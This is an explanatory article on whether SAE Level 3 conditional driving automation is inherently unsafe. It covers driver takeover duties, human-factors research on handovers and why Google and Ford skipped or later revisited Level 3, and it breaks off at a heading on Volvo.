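# Whether conditional driving automation is inherently unsafe

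## What is conditional driving automation, and what must the driver do?

With conditional driving automation, a car does all the driving on certain roads and in certain conditions. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the car signals. Engineers and regulators usually call it Level 3, after its place on the six-level scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. Few cars have it. In *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) counted three companies that had brought such a system to market by August 2025: Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW.

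A commuter driving on a motorway, for example, might run into a jam and see on the car's display that the automated system is available. The commuter presses a button, lets go of the wheel and opens a book. For twenty minutes the car creeps forward, keeps its distance and brakes when a van squeezes in ahead. The manufacturer built this system for dense traffic only, so when the jam clears, the car sounds a chime and displays an instruction to drive. The commuter has some seconds to put the book down, look at the road and take the wheel. The argument about Level 3 is almost entirely about this handover.

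### Who watches the road, and who acts

SAE International classifies driving automation systems by how they divide the dynamic driving task between person and machine. This task is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a car in traffic. It has six parts: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and using lights, horn and signals to make the car noticeable to others. It does not include choosing the destination or the route.

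At Level 0 the driver does all of this, and at Level 1 a system takes over either steering or speed. At Level 5 the system drives wherever a typically skilled person could. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and the driver's role in the same jam differs at each.

With a Level 2 system (partial driving automation), the car would creep forward in much the same way, but the commuter could not read during the trip. The system steers and controls speed but recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch all the time and correct mistakes at once, whether or not a warning sounds. Under UN Regulation 171 (published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database), which governs Level 2 systems, drivers may disengage from driving only at Levels 3 to 5.

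In the example, the Level 3 system also monitors the road. The commuter is still responsible for the fallback, which means responding when the system can no longer continue because something has failed or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle.

A Level 4 system (high driving automation) also handles the fallback. The car might still sound a chime as the jam clears, since somebody has to drive the rest of the way. But a commuter who had dozed off could ignore it without harm, because the car would bring itself to a safe stop. SAE International therefore classes the person in a Level 4 car as a passenger while the system is on.

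| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and controls speed | System | System | System |
| Watches the road and responds | Person | System | System |
| Acts when the system cannot carry on | Person, at once | Person, usually after a takeover request | System |
| Role of the person in the driver's seat | Driver | Fallback-ready user | Passenger |

The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and traffic. The commuter's system has a narrow domain, limited to congested motorways in fair weather. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the international rule for approving automated lane keeping systems, restricts them to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and oncoming traffic is physically separated. It first capped their speed at 60 km/h and now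 allows up to 130 km/h. A Level 3 system must enforce such limits itself. It must not switch on outside them, and it must issue a takeover request before the car crosses them.

The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. The usual example is a car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lamps flashing, though stopping in lane can also count. A Level 4 system can always reach this state unaided. At Level 3, SAE International expects the person to bring the car to this state, though some systems may be able to do it in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear shoulder alongside. UN Regulation 157 is stricter and requires the car to stop by itself if nobody responds.

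Automation levels apply to individual features, not whole cars. One vehicle can offer Level 2 assistance on the open motorway, Level 3 in traffic jams and Level 4 in a car park, so its owner has to know which is running. The manufacturer assigns each level. SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively establish a level, because it describes what the designers intend the person and the system to do. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is therefore still classed as its fallback-ready user, since the level shows only that the design relies on a person, not whether that person is reliable.

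J3016 dates from April 2021 and is still the current edition. The international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), was listed as "Current, Under Review" in the British standards catalogue in September 2026. The wording may change, because ISO/SAE opened a project for a successor in August 2023 and there is pressure for revision. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call J3016 the prevalent scheme but report that it was written for technical experts, while drivers now meet it in news stories and sales material. The middle levels confuse drivers most. Kim and colleagues cite a survey from before any Level 3 car had reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

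### What the fallback-ready user may and may not do

The person in a Level 3 car has a role between driver and passenger, which SAE International calls the fallback-ready user. This user must be qualified and able to drive, and "receptive" to takeover requests and to evident failures of the vehicle. Being receptive is less demanding than being watchful, just as people can notice a fire alarm when it rings without having watched it beforehand. The user need not check the road or the system's performance, and only has to be in a state to notice the takeover chime.

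Looking away from the road and reading are therefore compatible with the driver's role. So is using the car's own screen for something other than driving, which UN Regulation 157 anticipates by requiring the screen to stop that activity as soon as a takeover request begins. But the regulation applies to vehicles, not drivers' conduct, so what the commuter may legally do with those twenty minutes depends on the traffic law of the country the motorway is in.

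The driver must stay awake, because a sleeping person is not receptive to a request to take over. In an ordinary car, the role also requires the person to be in the driver's seat, so they cannot climb into the back to fetch a bag. They cannot be drunk, because they must be able to drive. Hua and colleagues list sleeping, leaving the seat and driving under the influence among the kinds of misuse that studies of Level 3 have documented, and they think misuse is likely enough that manufacturers should design for it. This is the main reason for driver monitoring, which uses cameras and sensors to check whether the person is awake, in place and able to respond.

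The person must also respond to some failures that come without a takeover request, a duty owners could easily miss. If a front tyre bursts, the car pulls hard to one side, and SAE International expects the person to feel it, take the wheel and get the car onto the shoulder. A broken suspension part or tie rod (the link that turns a front wheel) also calls for action. The person does not have to notice every fault. For example, if the glass drops out of a door mirror, the fault is hard to notice while reading a book and does not affect the system's driving.

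The driver has this duty because the automated system may have no sensor for a broken suspension arm. For the same reason, a Level 3 system must hand over control as soon as the driver asks for it, since the driver may have felt something the system has not detected. A Level 4 system may delay the handover until it is safe. UN Regulation 157 gives the driver slightly more protection by classing a sudden loss of tyre pressure as a severe vehicle failure. Under its definitions, the car responds to such a failure with a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe stop.

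Whether a person can fill this role is a fair and old question. Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studies how people work with automated machines at the University of Tsukuba, raised it with Japan's automotive engineers when the previous wording of the definition was new. In his slides, *自動運転に関するいくつかの論点* ("Some issues in automated driving"; Inagaki, 2016), he puts the definition of the fallback-ready user next to a question about whether anyone should build a system that assumes such a user. On a later slide, he asks whether people who must be ready at any moment can concentrate on work or relax at all, and, if they cannot, what the automation is for.

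### From the warning to steady driving

The handover starts when the system detects a limit or a fault, before the person knows of it. In the commuter's case, the surrounding traffic has sped up beyond what the system can handle. In other cases, a radar may have stopped giving reliable readings, or there may be a crash scene ahead that the car can't steer around. The rest of the handover depends on this detection, because the system gives no warning of a problem it misses.

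The car then issues a takeover request, which usually combines a message, a sound and sometimes a vibration. Hua and colleagues recommend using all three and raising the intensity in steps. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and in SAE International's example of the failed radar it also slows the car while the driver gets ready. UN Regulation 157 ordinarily gives the driver ten seconds to take over. Inagaki calculates that a car travels 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 333 metres at 120 km/h.

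The commuter looks up, which is perhaps the easiest part for a designer to help with. The United Nations requires the active system to operate whatever the driver would need to resume driving at any time, such as wipers, demisters and lights, so that the commuter does not look up at a fogged windscreen.

To drive safely, a person needs an up-to-date understanding of what is going on around the car, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Drivers build it up over time. Hua and colleagues report that people who monitor traffic for longer, and spread their glances more widely, have more of it. Somebody who has been reading has little. The commuter can see at a glance that there is a lorry ahead, but not that a motorcycle has just moved into the blind spot on the left. A driver would know about the motorcycle from having watched the mirror a few seconds earlier, when the commuter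 was still reading.

At Level 3, the driver must then decide what to do. If traffic has merely cleared, the obvious choice is to keep driving. The driver may need to change lanes at a crash scene, or stop on the shoulder if the car is damaged. The display may not show the reason for the request, which makes the decision harder.

Finally, the person steers, brakes or presses a button, and the system disengages. But the handover is not over until the car is travelling steadily under manual control, at a sensible speed and in the middle of its lane. A person who grabs the wheel within two seconds and swerves has not done better than one who takes six seconds and stays steady. Hua and colleagues therefore call for research into the quality of takeovers as well as their timing.

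A driver can fail at any step of taking over. They may not hear the chime, may misread the scene, may freeze even though they understand it, or may choose the right response but steer badly. Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily help with the others. For example, a louder alarm gets more people to look up but gives them no information about a nearby motorcycle.

### Planned and unplanned handovers

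Some handovers can be planned. The United Nations defines a planned event as one known in advance, for example when the system is activated, and cites a motorway exit. The end of the mapped road is another such event. In these cases the car can give notice early and at a quiet moment, and a driver who is reading can finish the paragraph before taking over.

An unplanned event is one whose time and place are not known in advance, although designers must assume that it will happen eventually. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. Faults such as a failed sensor also occur without warning. These handovers are harder because the system cannot alert the driver until it detects the problem, and because the driver must often take over in the same conditions that the system could not handle. Sudden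 heavy rain, for example, impairs both the cameras and the view of a driver who has not looked at the road for twenty minutes.

The end of the commuter's jam seems to count as unplanned under these definitions, since no map shows when traffic will clear, but it is a mild case with no obstacle in the way. Not every disturbance leads to a handover. In SAE International's example of worn lane markings, the system bridges a short gap with its digital map or by following the car ahead, and issues a takeover request only if the markings stay obscured for longer.

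Sudden emergencies mostly fall outside both groups. If the van that squeezed in ahead of the commuter had braked hard, the system would have had to avoid it, because responding to other vehicles is part of the driving task that a Level 3 system performs. Under UN Regulation 157, the car itself performs an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, would not prevent it. The person must be driving competently some seconds after a warning, whenever the system gives one, but is not expected to look up from a book and dodge a crash one second away.

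Critics argue that this design encourages people to disengage from driving and then relies on them to take over quickly. Defenders reply that narrow operating limits, long warnings and an automatic stop make the handover manageable.

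## Why do critics say the design itself is unsafe?

Critics have put the argument in many ways, but its core is four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reliable automation leads people to disengage from driving.
2. People who have disengaged need time to regain their awareness of the road and their skill at the wheel.
3. The car hands back control in the situations it handles worst.
4. Some of these situations leave little time.
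5. The design therefore relies on people when they are least able to help.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical claims about people and roads, so experiments or crash records could show them false. Premise 3 mostly follows from the definition of Level 3, since takeover requests come when the system reaches a limit or detects a fault. But the definition doesn't imply that these situations are hard for a person. Sudden heavy rain is hard for both the system and the driver, while almost anyone can drive on when a traffic jam clears.

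Level 3 cars are designed to let the driver look away from the road, for example to read a book. Their critics therefore don't have to show that drivers stop watching when they should be watching, as critics of Level 2 do.

Even if all four premises are true, their conclusion doesn't establish that the design is unsafe. It covers when the design depends on a person, but not how often that person will fail or what happens then. Critics must also show that nothing else will prevent the crash. Defenders of Level 3 mostly dispute this claim by pointing to the automatic stop.

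### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument is older than automated cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out most of it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial process plants, where computers kept production steady and operators had to step in when something went wrong. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what people would expect.

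Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Plants therefore need automatic alarms. But then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them log the readings does not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

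This objection applies most directly to Level 2. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, but it can still fail to request a takeover when one is needed, and a driver who is reading has little chance of noticing the failure. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator experiment in which their group switched off the automation without warning. On one drive, participants had to read message signs along the road, which kept them looking up. On the other, they also had to do a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever, as a Level 3 user might. With the extra task, drivers left their lane more often after the failure and took longer to regain control. The experiment shows how badly drivers can respond when the system fails without warning, but not how often a production car would fail this way.

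Bainbridge's second concern was lost skill. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a novice tends to overshoot and make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how hard and when to act, so years of watching a machine can leave an expert performing like a novice. An operator who takes over after those years may set the process swinging, and then cannot tell whether the fault or their own correction is to blame. The job also calls for more skill than usual, since something has probably gone wrong already.

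The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that people who control a plant by hand remember the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, and that this knowledge takes time to build up. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The commuter also needs time to understand the situation before taking over. A motorway lane is far simpler than a process plant, so this should take much less than half an hour, but the commuter usually has about ten seconds.

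The third problem is how designers divide the work. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These are often the hardest tasks, because the designer could not work out how to automate them, and the operator no longer gets practice on the easy ones. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. A plant can send its operators to a simulator every few months, but it is hard to imagine a carmaker doing this with its customers.

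### How well the premises stand up

Experiments support premise 1, with a qualification. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a study in which participants who needed to take over braked later if the automation had always worked than if it had worked only half the time, probably because they assumed the car would deal with the problem. But the paper also cites experiments in which automation improved drivers' awareness of the road when they had a reason to stay attentive, apparently because it freed them to look around. A Level 3 car removes much of that reason, since its main selling point is that drivers can do something else.

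Nobody disputes that people need some time to take over, and well over a hundred experiments have measured how long. The claim that drivers lose skill is weaker. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence that automation erodes skill, and most of the existing evidence is correlational. They present results from a 1958 laboratory study in which people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead. After a break of one or two years, participants did worse for about 15 minutes and then recovered. That is far too long for a handover, but these people had not practised at all during the break, whereas the owner of a car that drives itself only in motorway jams still does most of the driving.

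New drivers are a more serious worry. A research team at RMIT University in Melbourne (2024) found that experienced drivers took over better than inexperienced ones. Having driven at least 20,000 kilometres mattered most, while years of driving predicted little. If practice on the road makes the difference, people who learn to drive in highly automated cars will take longer to gain that practice. The team also found that drivers did not notice that their driving had got worse after a takeover, so they are unlikely to correct the problem themselves, for example by driving more cautiously for the first minute.

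Premise 4 depends most on the design. Merat and Louw point out that driving is continuous, whereas some control-room tasks can stop and restart when responsibility changes hands. They add that many of the limits on automation come from the road and can appear suddenly. But a manufacturer can restrict the system to roads and speeds at which this happens less often, or give drivers more time to take over. The premise is true of roads in general but may be nearly false in a slow motorway queue.

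### Proposals to drop Level 3, or the levels themselves

Some critics concluded that Level 3 should not exist. Bobbie Seppelt of the consultancy Touchstone Evaluations and Trent Victor of Volvo reported on a session at a 2015 symposium on automated vehicles in *Potential Solutions to Human Factors Challenges in Road Vehicle Automation* (2016). They held that the better the automation, the less attention drivers will pay to the traffic and the system, and the less able they will be to resume control. On this view, improving the system does not solve the problem and may make each handover worse.

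Seppelt and Victor suggested that engineers could accept the definitions of Levels 2 and 3 and design as well as possible within them, or the industry could drop Level 3 and keep only shared and delegated driving. In shared driving, which roughly matches Levels 1 and 2, people understand that they are responsible for driving and in control of it. In delegated driving, which matches Level 4 and above, nobody expects them to act as a fallback. Some developers skipped Level 3, including Google, which changed course after a trial with commuting employees.

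The second course would eliminate the fallback-ready user, but drivers could still disengage. Drivers who share control with a very good system still have to watch it, which Bainbridge thought people could not keep doing. The proposal therefore works only if designers can keep people involved in the driving.

In *Unsafe At Any Level* (Communications of the ACM, 2020), Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military, criticised the whole scale. They started from the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California in 2018. Tesla argued that the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga replied that decades of research had made such crashes foreseeable, and that designers can be legally liable when they leave out a precaution and scientists could have predicted the resulting harm. They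 compared the driver to someone whose only teammate has all the instructions and may stop at any moment without notice, leaving that person to finish the job and take all the blame if it fails.

This argument applies only partly to Level 3, because Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. A Level 3 user need not supervise the car and normally gets notice before taking over, so two of the complaints mostly don't apply. The criticism of leftover tasks still does. The levels describe what the automation does and assign the rest to a person, whether or not a person can do it. Canellas and Haga note that SAE International calls its scale a classification that imposes no requirements. A car can therefore meet the definition of Level 3 even if no one has shown that a person can manage their share of the work.

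### Where twelve specialists agreed and disagreed

For *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (2017), Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues interviewed twelve human factors researchers in April and May 2015, before any Level 3 car was on sale. The interviewees broadly agreed that a system could be unsafe if it takes people out of the driving task but still needs them to step in, though they disagreed about what should follow from this.

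Nick Reed of Britain's Transport Research Laboratory thought it unrealistic to expect drivers to stay alert and quickly regain awareness when asked to take over. He added that if cars could cope safely with a driver who did not respond, full automation must be close. Maxime Flament of ERTICO, a European transport technology organisation, expected manufacturers to refuse to sell Level 3 cars that could not reach a minimal risk condition when the driver did not respond, and concluded that Level 3 might never come to market. He was right that this capability would matter, since UN Regulation 157 now requires it, but three companies have sold Level 3 cars.

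Marieke Martens, of the Dutch research institute TNO and the University of Twente, took nearly the opposite view and did not believe in Level 2, because drivers cannot watch the road and the automation for long periods. Martens thought Level 3 would be feasible on motorways within five years, and argued that Level 2 systems would work well only if they were reliable enough to be Level 3. Marjan Hagenzieker of Delft University of Technology shared the critics' worry about fading skills, but thought that Levels 3 and 4 on selected stretches of road could eventually make driving safer.

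Others wanted to avoid the middle levels of automation. Jan Andersson, of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, thought that going straight to Level 5 would avoid most of the human and legal problems, but he expected a gradual rollout. Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton preferred automation that stays in the background and intervenes only when a driver gets into trouble, as emergency braking does. He thought cars should take over the driving only once people no longer have to supervise them or accept liability for them.

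These are expert opinions, and they are not independent, since nine of the twelve researchers worked on the same European project and all twelve co-authored the paper. Kyriakidis and colleagues noted that the warnings closely resembled those in a 1951 report on air traffic control, and asked whether human factors research had made little fundamental progress or was right to keep repeating itself. They also acknowledged that experts may underestimate how fast industry moves. Still, researchers who accepted much the same facts about human attention came to opposite conclusions about Level 3, so those facts alone cannot settle the question.

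### Keeping the user partly involved

One reply to the critics is to limit how far people disengage. Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023) interviewed 15 experts from universities, research centres and vehicle manufacturers for *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3 conditional … driving safe*. The experts wanted users to keep the physical and perceptual state of an ordinary driver, so that designers would only have to deal with attention, alertness and motivation. They would limit other activities to those on the car's own entertainment system, which could interrupt or block them when traffic required it. For example, a commuter could watch a film on the dashboard but not read a paperback, and the film might pause near a busy junction.

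Such restrictions would probably make the handover easier, but they give up some of what makes Level 3 attractive. Proposing them also largely concedes premise 1, since harmless activities don't need restricting. The restrictions could also backfire. A commuter whose film keeps pausing might pick up a phone, which the car cannot pause. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to the discipline of human factors itself, where the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can also make a problem worse.

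### Shared or traded control

In another reply, de Winter and two colleagues (2022) question whether keeping people involved is safer at all. Their paper grew out of classroom debates they had held over ten years. Under traded control, the person and the automation drive at different times, as at Level 3, while under shared control they drive at the same time. The debate focused on haptic shared control, in which the driver keeps their hands on the steering wheel and the system applies a gentle force to it, so the driver can feel which way the system is steering and push back.

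Abbink argued that the driver and the car should share control rather than pass it back and forth. He blamed loss of awareness, loss of skill and misuse on the decision to trade control, not on automation itself. Warnings of 10 to 30 seconds might give people time to return to driving, but their skills would still fade and they might still take more risks. He cited a simulator study in which a sensor failed just before a bend. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone in the automated condition left the road.

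De Winter replied that a complete, unannounced failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that anyone counting the crashes automation causes should also count those it prevents. The benefits of sharing control looked small. In one simulator study, drivers strayed from the middle of the lane by an average of 7.4 centimetres with haptic steering and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could cancel out the gain.

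De Winter used results from another simulator experiment to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 steering emergencies if the automation chose correctly 99% of the time. He estimated 10 collisions if the automation steered alone, 55 if it guided the driver's hands strongly and 228 if it guided them weakly. The 99% is an assumption, and the automation in this example never hands control to a person who has been reading. The estimate is therefore a good reason to let the car handle sudden emergencies, as UN Regulation 157 already does, but it is not evidence that handovers are safe.

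Abbink accepted that traded control is the best solution once automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility while it is active, so much of the dispute is about how good the automation is, and where. Petermeijer, the third author, proposed a compromise. On simple, structured roads, a car can often give early warning, so drivers make few mistakes and trading control makes sense, provided the car can also bring itself to safety. In a city, nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have to take over, so the driver should stay involved. Petermeijer's example of a suitable setting was Mercedes-Benz's system, which at the time worked on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h and gave ten seconds' warning. The compromise is plausible, but the authors describe the performance curves behind it as hypothetical.

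Seppelt and Victor argue that better automation makes people worse at taking over. It also makes urgent requests to take over rarer, and the risk depends on both effects. If an improved system issues a tenth as many urgent requests but drivers are twice as likely to mishandle each one, the number of mishandled requests still falls by 80%. If requests fell by only a third, that number would rise. Critics tend to stress the first effect and defenders the second, and neither argument includes the actual numbers.

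### Three meanings of "inherently unsafe"

The strongest version of the claim is that no Level 3 design can be acceptably safe. A single counterexample would refute it, such as a car that, over enough kilometres, had no more serious crashes than sober, attentive drivers on the same roads. The critics' premises do not rule out such a car, because premise 4 depends on where the system operates. Bainbridge's recommendations also leave room for it. She advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Stopping a car is fairly safe in a slow motorway jam and much less so in a fast-moving lane. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

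Someone who holds this view could reply, in line with Reed's remark, that a car able to cope without its driver is really a Level 4 car. But then no safe car could count as Level 3, and the claim that Level 3 is inherently unsafe would be true by definition and give no information about the danger. SAE International also classifies cars by their designers' intent, so a car with an emergency stop can still be Level 3.

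A narrower claim is that a design is unsafe if it meets only SAE International's minimum definition, which does not require an automatic stop. Gerber and colleagues object that the definition does not specify what state a fallback-ready user has to be in, or how people are supposed to reach it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2019) also criticize the definition in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*. Refuting the narrower claim would require showing that ordinary owners, including those who fall asleep, have acceptably few crashes in cars with no automatic stop and no driver monitoring. It seems unlikely that anyone would approve such a trial. The narrower claim is the easiest version of the criticism to defend, but it does not apply to cars that have these safeguards.

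The remaining possibility is that Level 3 will in practice be less safe than the alternatives. This could be true even if some Level 3 cars are acceptably safe. Many bad handovers would not be enough to prove it, because the automation could prevent more crashes than the handovers cause. Refuting it would take crash data from similar drivers on the same roads, covering both the time the system is driving and the minutes after a handover. The result also depends on which alternative Level 3 is compared with. Data showing that it is safer than manual driving would not resolve Seppelt and Victor's objection, because they wanted to replace Level 3 with shared and delegated driving.

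## Why did some developers decide to skip Level 3?

Google, Ford and Volvo each announced in the 2010s that they would skip Level 3 and build cars that need no human fallback. Google based its decision partly on a trial with its own employees, so its case offers the most evidence to examine.

### Google's commuters

Google's self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, did not initially aim to remove the driver. In a blog post from before the trial, *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels*, Google hoped that automation would one day let people be more productive in their cars. For the time being, team members would commute in the cars alone instead of in pairs and take back control when necessary.

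Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) gives the fullest account of what came next. By autumn 2012 the software was good enough for the team to try it on Google employees who did not work on the project. The volunteers used Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. Each drove to the motorway, merged by hand, settled into a single lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage, and that they should pay attention "100% of the time" and had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this and knew that cameras would film them.

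The volunteers liked the system. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work, and a man who loved driving his sports car was happy to let the Lexus handle his commute. But people did not watch the road as they had promised. One man, travelling at 65 mph (about 105 km/h), turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. Google concluded that people trust technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it difficult to switch in and out of driving.

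The team considered features that would keep drivers engaged enough to take over. Looking back in 2015, Google illustrated the difficulty with outside research, including a study published that August by the US road safety regulator, in which some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. A car doing 65 mph covers almost 500 metres in that time. That was the slowest response, not a typical one, but Google also doubted that a driver who had just taken over would understand the traffic well enough to make the right decision. But Google said the commuter tests were what led it to develop cars that drive from start to finish without human intervention. In testimony to the US Senate, it gave the takeover problem as its reason for announcing a prototype of such a car in 2014.

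John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later added that an employee had fallen asleep at the wheel. In October 2017 he showed reporters videos of employees napping, putting on makeup and using their phones while the cars travelled at up to 56 mph. "What we found was pretty scary," he said (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). Krafcik thought they would struggle to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness", which is similar to what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. He said the company gave up on human takeovers a couple of days after the nap.

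Krafcik told the story again at the Frankfurt motor show in 2019. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* describes a project that involved a handful of employees and lasted only a few weeks. Google had warned them that it would take the cars away from anyone who broke the rules. Business Insider reported that the driver who fell asleep was travelling at about 55 mph. Like Seppelt and Victor, Krafcik concluded that people will trust a driver assistance system too much if it works well.

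These accounts don't quite match. The 2015 post dates the trial to autumn 2012 and doesn't mention anyone sleeping, while Krafcik dated it to 2013 and described the nap as the turning point. In a press report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2017), a Waymo spokesman disputed some other versions of the story but confirmed that the laptop search and other "egregious" acts had contributed to ending the experiment. There is little doubt that the volunteers behaved badly, but it is less certain that a single nap changed the company's strategy.

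### What the trial can show

Under SAE International's definitions, these commuters were doing the job of a Level 2 driver because they had to watch the road all the time. They could take their hands off the wheel, so the nearest equivalent today is hands-free Level 2. Krafcik's conclusion, however, was about something closer to Level 3. He said that after watching the videos, the company judged that a system that asks drivers to step in when an alert sounds was unsafe.

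The trial is strong evidence that some people soon stop supervising. The volunteers had clear instructions, had signed a promise, were on camera and could lose the car if they broke the rules. An ordinary owner has fewer reasons to follow the rules. The volunteers, who were Google employees, may have trusted the technology more than most people would, and Google never published how many took part or what share of them looked away. But even a few cases show that a signed promise and a camera are not enough to keep everyone supervising.

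Google's observations are much weaker evidence about Level 3, where most of the behavior that alarmed the company would be allowed. Someone who types on a laptop while a Level 3 system drives is using the system as the manufacturer intended. The important question is how well that person takes over after a warning, and Google published no response times, no count of failed takeovers and no measure of how people drove afterwards. A video of somebody putting on makeup shows that they have stopped watching the road, but not what they would do in the ten seconds after a warning.

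The sleeping driver is more relevant, because a Level 3 user must also stay awake. If people fall asleep within weeks when they have been told to watch the road, they may well do so when they are allowed to look away. But watching an empty lane for half an hour is dull, and a film or a work call might keep the same person awake. The trial had no second group with permission to look away, so it can't show which effect is larger. The accounts also don't describe any alarm in the car that would have woken the sleeper. Driver monitoring in a Level 3 car should detect closed eyes while the system is still driving normally, when there is time to wake the person or stop.

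According to the 2015 post, Google wanted not only to improve safety but also to help everyone get around, including people who cannot drive. Level 3 could never serve them, however good the handover, because its user has to be a qualified driver.

The post ends with a guess that making bored or tired people pay attention is probably as hard as making a car drive itself. Much of the case for skipping Level 3 depends on this guess. If the two problems are about equally hard, it makes sense to work on driverless cars, because they don't need a person to pay attention. But if driverless cars are far harder to develop, a company that skips Level 3 may spend many years with nothing to sell. Waymo opened its ride-hailing service in Arizona in 2018, and its cars still had backup drivers behind the wheel in 2019.

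### Ford skipped Level 3, then came back to it

Ford announced on 16 August 2016 that it would have a Level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, ready for ride-sharing services in 2021. IHS Automotive noted at the time that the plan skipped Level 3. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*, Ford's head of product development, Raj Nair, said "It's not about level three automation," because that would still require a driver.

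Ford's reasons became clearer in February 2017, when Nair said it was human nature to trust the vehicle more and more and to feel no need to pay attention (Carrier Management, 2017). The press turned this into a story about Ford engineers falling asleep in test cars, which Ford denied, according to an editor's note in Insurance Journal's *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles* (2017). Ford still said that high automation short of full autonomy could give drivers a false sense of security and make it hard for them to regain awareness and control.

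Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, also had a commercial objection. He said that owners would wonder why they had paid extra for a Level 3 car if it kept reminding them to stay alert. This makes Nair's problem harder to solve, because such reminders are the obvious remedy for drivers who stop paying attention.

The driverless plan failed. In the same month Ford had announced a $1 billion investment in Argo AI, a start-up that was to build its self-driving technology. In 2022 Ford shut Argo AI down and cancelled its plans for fully self-driving cars. Doug Field, who leads Ford's work on electric vehicles and software, called the task "harder than putting a man on the moon", according to Transport Topics' *Ford Hints at Robotaxis With Plans for Eyes-Off-Road Tech* (2026). For Ford, Google's guess about which of the two problems was harder looks wrong, or at least the driverless problem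 was too hard to solve with the time and money Ford was willing to spend. Ford moved some of Argo AI's staff to a new subsidiary, Latitude AI, whose job was to equip Ford's cars with a hands-free, eyes-off system, according to S&P Global's *Ford creates Latitude AI subsidiary to develop future automated driving technologies*.

On 7 January 2026 Ford, which had once wanted to skip Level 3, reversed its position. In a company statement published during the CES technology show, Field wrote that "L3 eyes-off driving will be road ready in 2028" (Ford, 2026). Claims Journal (2026) reported that the system will work on certain highways, use lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and cost extra. Field told Transport Topics that people are short of time and would come to demand a car in which they could hold a video call or watch something. Ford now treats Level 3 as a possible route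 to driverless cars. Field did not rule out robotaxis later, and said that Ford's long-term strategy would depend on how far it took Level 3.

Field's published reasons concern customers and costs. Neither his statement nor the interview explains how Ford would deal with its own 2017 warning that drivers struggle to regain awareness. The reversal is therefore little evidence that handovers have become safer, though it does weaken the argument that carmakers who look closely at Level 3 decide against it.

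Ford's next product will come before any of this, and it still requires supervision. On 3 December 2026 the company announced a second generation of BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, for the Fathom, an electric pickup due in 2027 from $28,350. The truck will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp on suitable highways while the driver watches, Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*, and Ford intends to extend this to whole journeys within a few years. Sammy Omari, who runs Latitude AI, defended the gradual approach to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The price is really the point*, saying that Ford's average truck customer is 55 and that such buyers are slower to hand over control. Until 2028 at the earliest, Ford will depend on its customers to supervise the system, which Google's volunteers failed to do.

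### Volvo's two kinds of driving

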